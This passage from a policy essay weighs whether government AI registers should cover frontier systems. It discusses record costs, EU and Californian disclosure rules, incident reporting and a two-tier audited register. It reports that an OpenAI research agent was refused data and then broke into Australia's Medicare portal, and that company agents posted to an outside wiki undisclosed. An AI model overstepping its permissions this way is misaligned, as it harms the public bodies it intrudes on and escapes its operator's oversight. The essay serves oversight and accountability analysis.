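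Cost is the usual complaint about the third claim, but writing the records wouldn't take long. Suppose a department has 40 deployments that affect the public. Each record takes 20 hours in its first year, including the time spent chasing information and getting clearance, and six updates take two hours each:

40 × (20 + 6 × 2) = 1,280 hours

That is about 80% of one full-time post, or under eight minutes a year for each employee in a department of 10,000. Producing the evidence takes much more work. Re-running 500 past claims every month, as the invented agency does, could easily take more staff time than all the writing, and an agency short of staff may publish its supplier's figures instead, as Camden did. However, an agency that lets an agent write to claimants ought to run these tests whether or not it publishes the results, and if it can't, it probably shouldn't be running the agent.

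Little evidence supports the fourth claim. Few of the investigations described earlier began with a register, and nobody has measured how often filling in a record makes an agency more careful.

Officials have a new reason to consult a register when a fault or a ban affects a model that many departments share. In other cases, the best remedy is to make someone responsible for reading the records. A law could require the national audit office to check a sample every year and publish what it finds. Without such a duty, extending registers to frontier systems would probably achieve little.

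### Would a register have shown the attacks of 2026?

Two attacks on public bodies in 2026 made AI a security problem for governments, so a wider register might seem to offer protection. In the first, an OpenAI agent broke into a website with statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from emails and text messages presented to parliament. The table also gives the date of the prime minister's announcement.

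| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent fails to get non-public data from a health statistics institute, then breaks into the Medicare portal |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team has documented the breach internally |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a Services Australia mailbox meant for security tip-offs from the public |
| 11 September | Staff see the email, almost 36 hours after it arrived |
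| 15 September | Services Australia confirms the vulnerability |
| About 19 September | The prime minister's office and the national AI Safety Institute find out |
| 24 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announces the breach |

*OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that OpenAI had asked the agent to research public spending on medicine. The agent was internal and lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, and it retrieved both public and non-public files. *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (SBS News, 2026) quotes Albanese as saying that nobody believed it had accessed personal information "at this stage".

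A register of Australian government systems would not have included this agent, because the government wasn't running it. At most, a register could have supplied a better contact address. If OpenAI had reached someone who read the email at once, Services Australia would have gained about a day and a half of the 97 days between the breach and the announcement.

A register would have been more useful afterwards. Once the government knew what the agent had done, an obvious question was which Australian agencies were running agents from the same company with open internet access. The agencies' transparency statements are too general to show this.

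The second attack hit DWP, Britain's benefits department, on 26 November. DWP took down its online welfare and pension services as a precaution, but payments continued. AIAIAI.FYI's *DWP restores universal credit online platform six days after AI-enabled cyber-attack* (2026) reports that pension and disability benefit services were still offline on 2 December.

AI's role in the attack is less certain. *Cyberattack on British government was AI-enabled, Prime Minister says* (Martin, 2026) reports that Andy Burnham confirmed to a committee of MPs that the attackers had used AI, while his office said only that the attack's speed and nature suggested it. Nobody has explained whether AI helped human hackers or carried out the attack itself. The British government hasn't named a suspect and has found no evidence that anyone took personal data. Canada made a similar statement about its own networks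 the same day, and *DWP and Canada AI-Enabled Cyber Attacks* (KBY Technologies, 2026) notes that neither government has published its evidence.

Again, a register wouldn't have revealed the attack, since it lists the systems the state runs, not those outsiders use against it. A good record could still help people cope with the outage. Suppose the hypothetical benefits agent had sent evidence requests just before its agency's website went down for six days. Claimants would have lost six of their 28 days to reply, and the system would have closed some claims without an officer seeing them. An adviser who had read the record would know to ask whether the agency had paused the deadlines.

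### Attackers, suppliers and unpredictable models

Publishing records could make attacks easier. Each record may reveal little, but someone who reads them all can work out which departments share a model, and AI makes this quick. *Designing transparency for government AI* describes the balance between openness and cyber security as something the British government is still researching.

The attacks of 2026 suggest that hiding the model's name would give limited protection. According to Martin, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks shortly before the one on DWP, but stressed that these attacks did not exploit new kinds of weakness. In Australia, the agent needed no account or password and came across the flaw while looking for spending figures. Departments would gain more by fixing such flaws than by withholding their suppliers' names.

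The danger is greater when someone discovers a way to manipulate a particular release of a model. Until the supplier fixes the flaw, attackers could use the register to find departments using that release. The register could let an agency hide the version number for, say, 30 days, and then show it again automatically unless the agency renews the request.

Agencies also can't report what their suppliers don't tell them. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report*, part of an index that scores developers on disclosure, lists OpenAI's main sources of new human-generated training data, and the instructions it gave those sources, as "Not disclosed". A benefits agency could do without both, and it can ask in the contract for what it does need, such as notice of changes. A small agency may have too little bargaining power to get this, so it makes sense for a central purchasing body to negotiate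 for all agencies.

European law will help a little. Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the amendments to the AI Act that came into force on 27 July 2026. A company that supplies a model for someone else's high-risk system must specify in a written agreement what information and technical access it will provide. But when an agency turns a general product into a high-risk system, the original supplier can withhold its documentation if it has clearly prohibited that use, so it might avoid the duty by adding one sentence to its terms.

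Even an agency that got everything it asked for couldn't predict all of an agent's behaviour. An accurate purpose field for the Medicare agent might have read "researches public spending on medicine", which sounds harmless. A list of permissions would have been more informative, because it could show that the agent was able to reach outside websites and send them instructions. But a reader couldn't have learned from it that the agent would try to break in when refused.

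Test results and monthly incident figures are the best answer to this objection because they come closer to describing what an agent does. But they depend on the operator noticing its agent's behaviour. OpenAI found the Medicare breach in a retrospective review of billions of agent runs, up to 54 days after it happened, and few government departments could monitor their agents better than that. A record that lists "no known incidents" should therefore explain how the agency looks for them, so that readers can tell whether the agent behaved well or nobody was checking.

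### What other disclosure rules reveal, and to whom

| Route | What it reveals | Who sees it |
|---|---|---|
| EU database, public part | High-risk systems and the public bodies that use them | Anyone |
| EU database, closed part | High-risk systems for policing, migration, asylum and border control | The European Commission and national authorities |
| EU duties for general-purpose models | How the developer built and tested the model | Mainly the EU's AI Office and companies that build on the model |
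| California's SB 53 | The developer's safety plans and a report on each new frontier model | Anyone, except for incident reports |
| Incident reporting | What went wrong in one case | Usually regulators |
| Closed register | Whatever agencies enter | Auditors or selected legislators |

The EU database is the closest to a government register. Most public bodies that use a high-risk system will have to add their own entry, with a summary of their fundamental rights assessment. The AI Act counts systems that assess eligibility for public benefits as high-risk, so the invented agent would need an entry if its agency were in the EU. A general office assistant wouldn't need one unless the agency used it for a purpose the Act lists as high-risk.

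The Act also has an exemption for systems on the high-risk list that pose no significant risk, for instance because they only do preparatory work. Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission announced Proposal for Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation* reports that in November 2025 the Commission proposed ending suppliers' duty to register such systems. The final law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), keeps the duty but shortens the form, and calls registration "crucial for effective market surveillance and public accountability". Keeping the duty was right for tools that only "support" staff, since outsiders can dispute an exemption only if they know about it.

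The database won't help anyone for a while. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, lists 2 December 2027 as the date the rules start to apply to stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 as the date for AI built into regulated products. The closed part of the database is also a warning to anyone designing a register, because it covers the systems that worry campaigners most, and the public won't be able to see whether police forces have filled in their entries.

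Developer duties have started sooner. Under the AI Act, companies that offer general-purpose models must publish a summary of their training data and give fuller documentation to the AI Office when it asks. The EU's code of practice sets out how to do this. European Parliament researchers point out that following the code doesn't create a legal presumption that a company complies, whereas following an official technical standard would. The Commission had not requested such a standard for these models by October 2026.

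California's SB 53, as passed in 2025, requires the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to release a report with each new frontier model. There are also voluntary schemes. According to an answer in *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, on the OECD's site, outside testers had access to versions of GPT-4o for months before release, and METR and Apollo are among the independent labs that have tested OpenAI's models. An agency choosing a model should read such reports, but a claimant can't learn from them whether a benefits office uses the model or for what purpose.

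Incident reporting would have helped Australia most. A rule requiring developers to tell an affected body within 72 hours of documenting a breach would have moved the email from 10 September to 15 August at the latest, 26 days earlier. Existing rules might not have required that email. SB 53 defines a critical incident mainly by death, injury or catastrophic risk, which a break-in at a statistics website probably doesn't involve. The AI Act requires suppliers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents, and the 2026 amendments send those reports to the AI Office when one company made both the system and the model. The Act's reporting duty probably doesn't cover an internal research agent.

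Leaving disclosure to the developer hasn't worked well. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that outside researchers found about 17,000 posts on a long-dormant German wiki for software developers. OpenAI then acknowledged that its agents had written to outside websites and that it had not publicly disclosed this, and promised a framework for reporting such behaviour. It emailed Services Australia within a week of that acknowledgement, almost a month after documenting the Medicare breach. The timing may be a coincidence, but a company that sets its own deadline for disclosure can wait until outsiders are asking questions.

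For systems outside the EU's high-risk list, only a register would show together which public body uses a system, which model it runs on and whom it affects. Filling that gap is the best reason to extend registers, but the gap is fairly narrow. A government that could pass only one new rule on frontier AI would probably do more good by requiring incident reporting.

### A public record with a confidential one behind it

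A closed register would avoid most of the security problems and let auditors see everything. But residents couldn't use it and would have to trust that somebody was reading it. A two-tier register would keep a short public record for each deployment and a fuller confidential one under the same identifier.

The fields would divide as they did for the invented agent, with exact limits, full instructions and unfixed flaws in the confidential record and most of the rest in public. Four rules would make the arrangement harder to abuse:

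- Every confidential record has a public entry, even if the entry gives only the department and the reason for secrecy.
- A decision to withhold a field lapses after a year unless the audit office agrees to renew it.
- The audit office checks a random sample against the systems' real permissions and publishes the error rate.
- A committee of legislators can read any confidential record and question the official responsible.

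A small sample can expose widespread carelessness. Suppose a government has 300 confidential records and auditors check 30 of them. If 30 of the 300 leave out an important permission, the auditors have a 96% chance of picking at least one. If only six do, the chance falls to 47%. Auditors should therefore check every agent that can close a case or send a decision, and sample the rest.

The design has serious weaknesses. Agencies would be tempted to move embarrassing answers into the confidential record, and DWP has already withheld 17 fields from its record on the benefit advances model. The yearly renewal would limit this only if the audit office were willing to refuse renewal, and its staff may know less about AI than the department does. Legislators who found something alarming might be unable to talk about it, but they could at least publish how many records they had read and how many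 they thought should be more open.

The confidential records would be worth stealing, since they would list the powers and unfixed flaws of every important agent in government. After the attack on DWP, putting them all in one database would be hard to justify. Each agency could keep its own records, and the central register could hold only the identifiers, the public records and the date an auditor last visited. This would slow auditors down, but an attacker who got into one agency's records would learn only about its agents.
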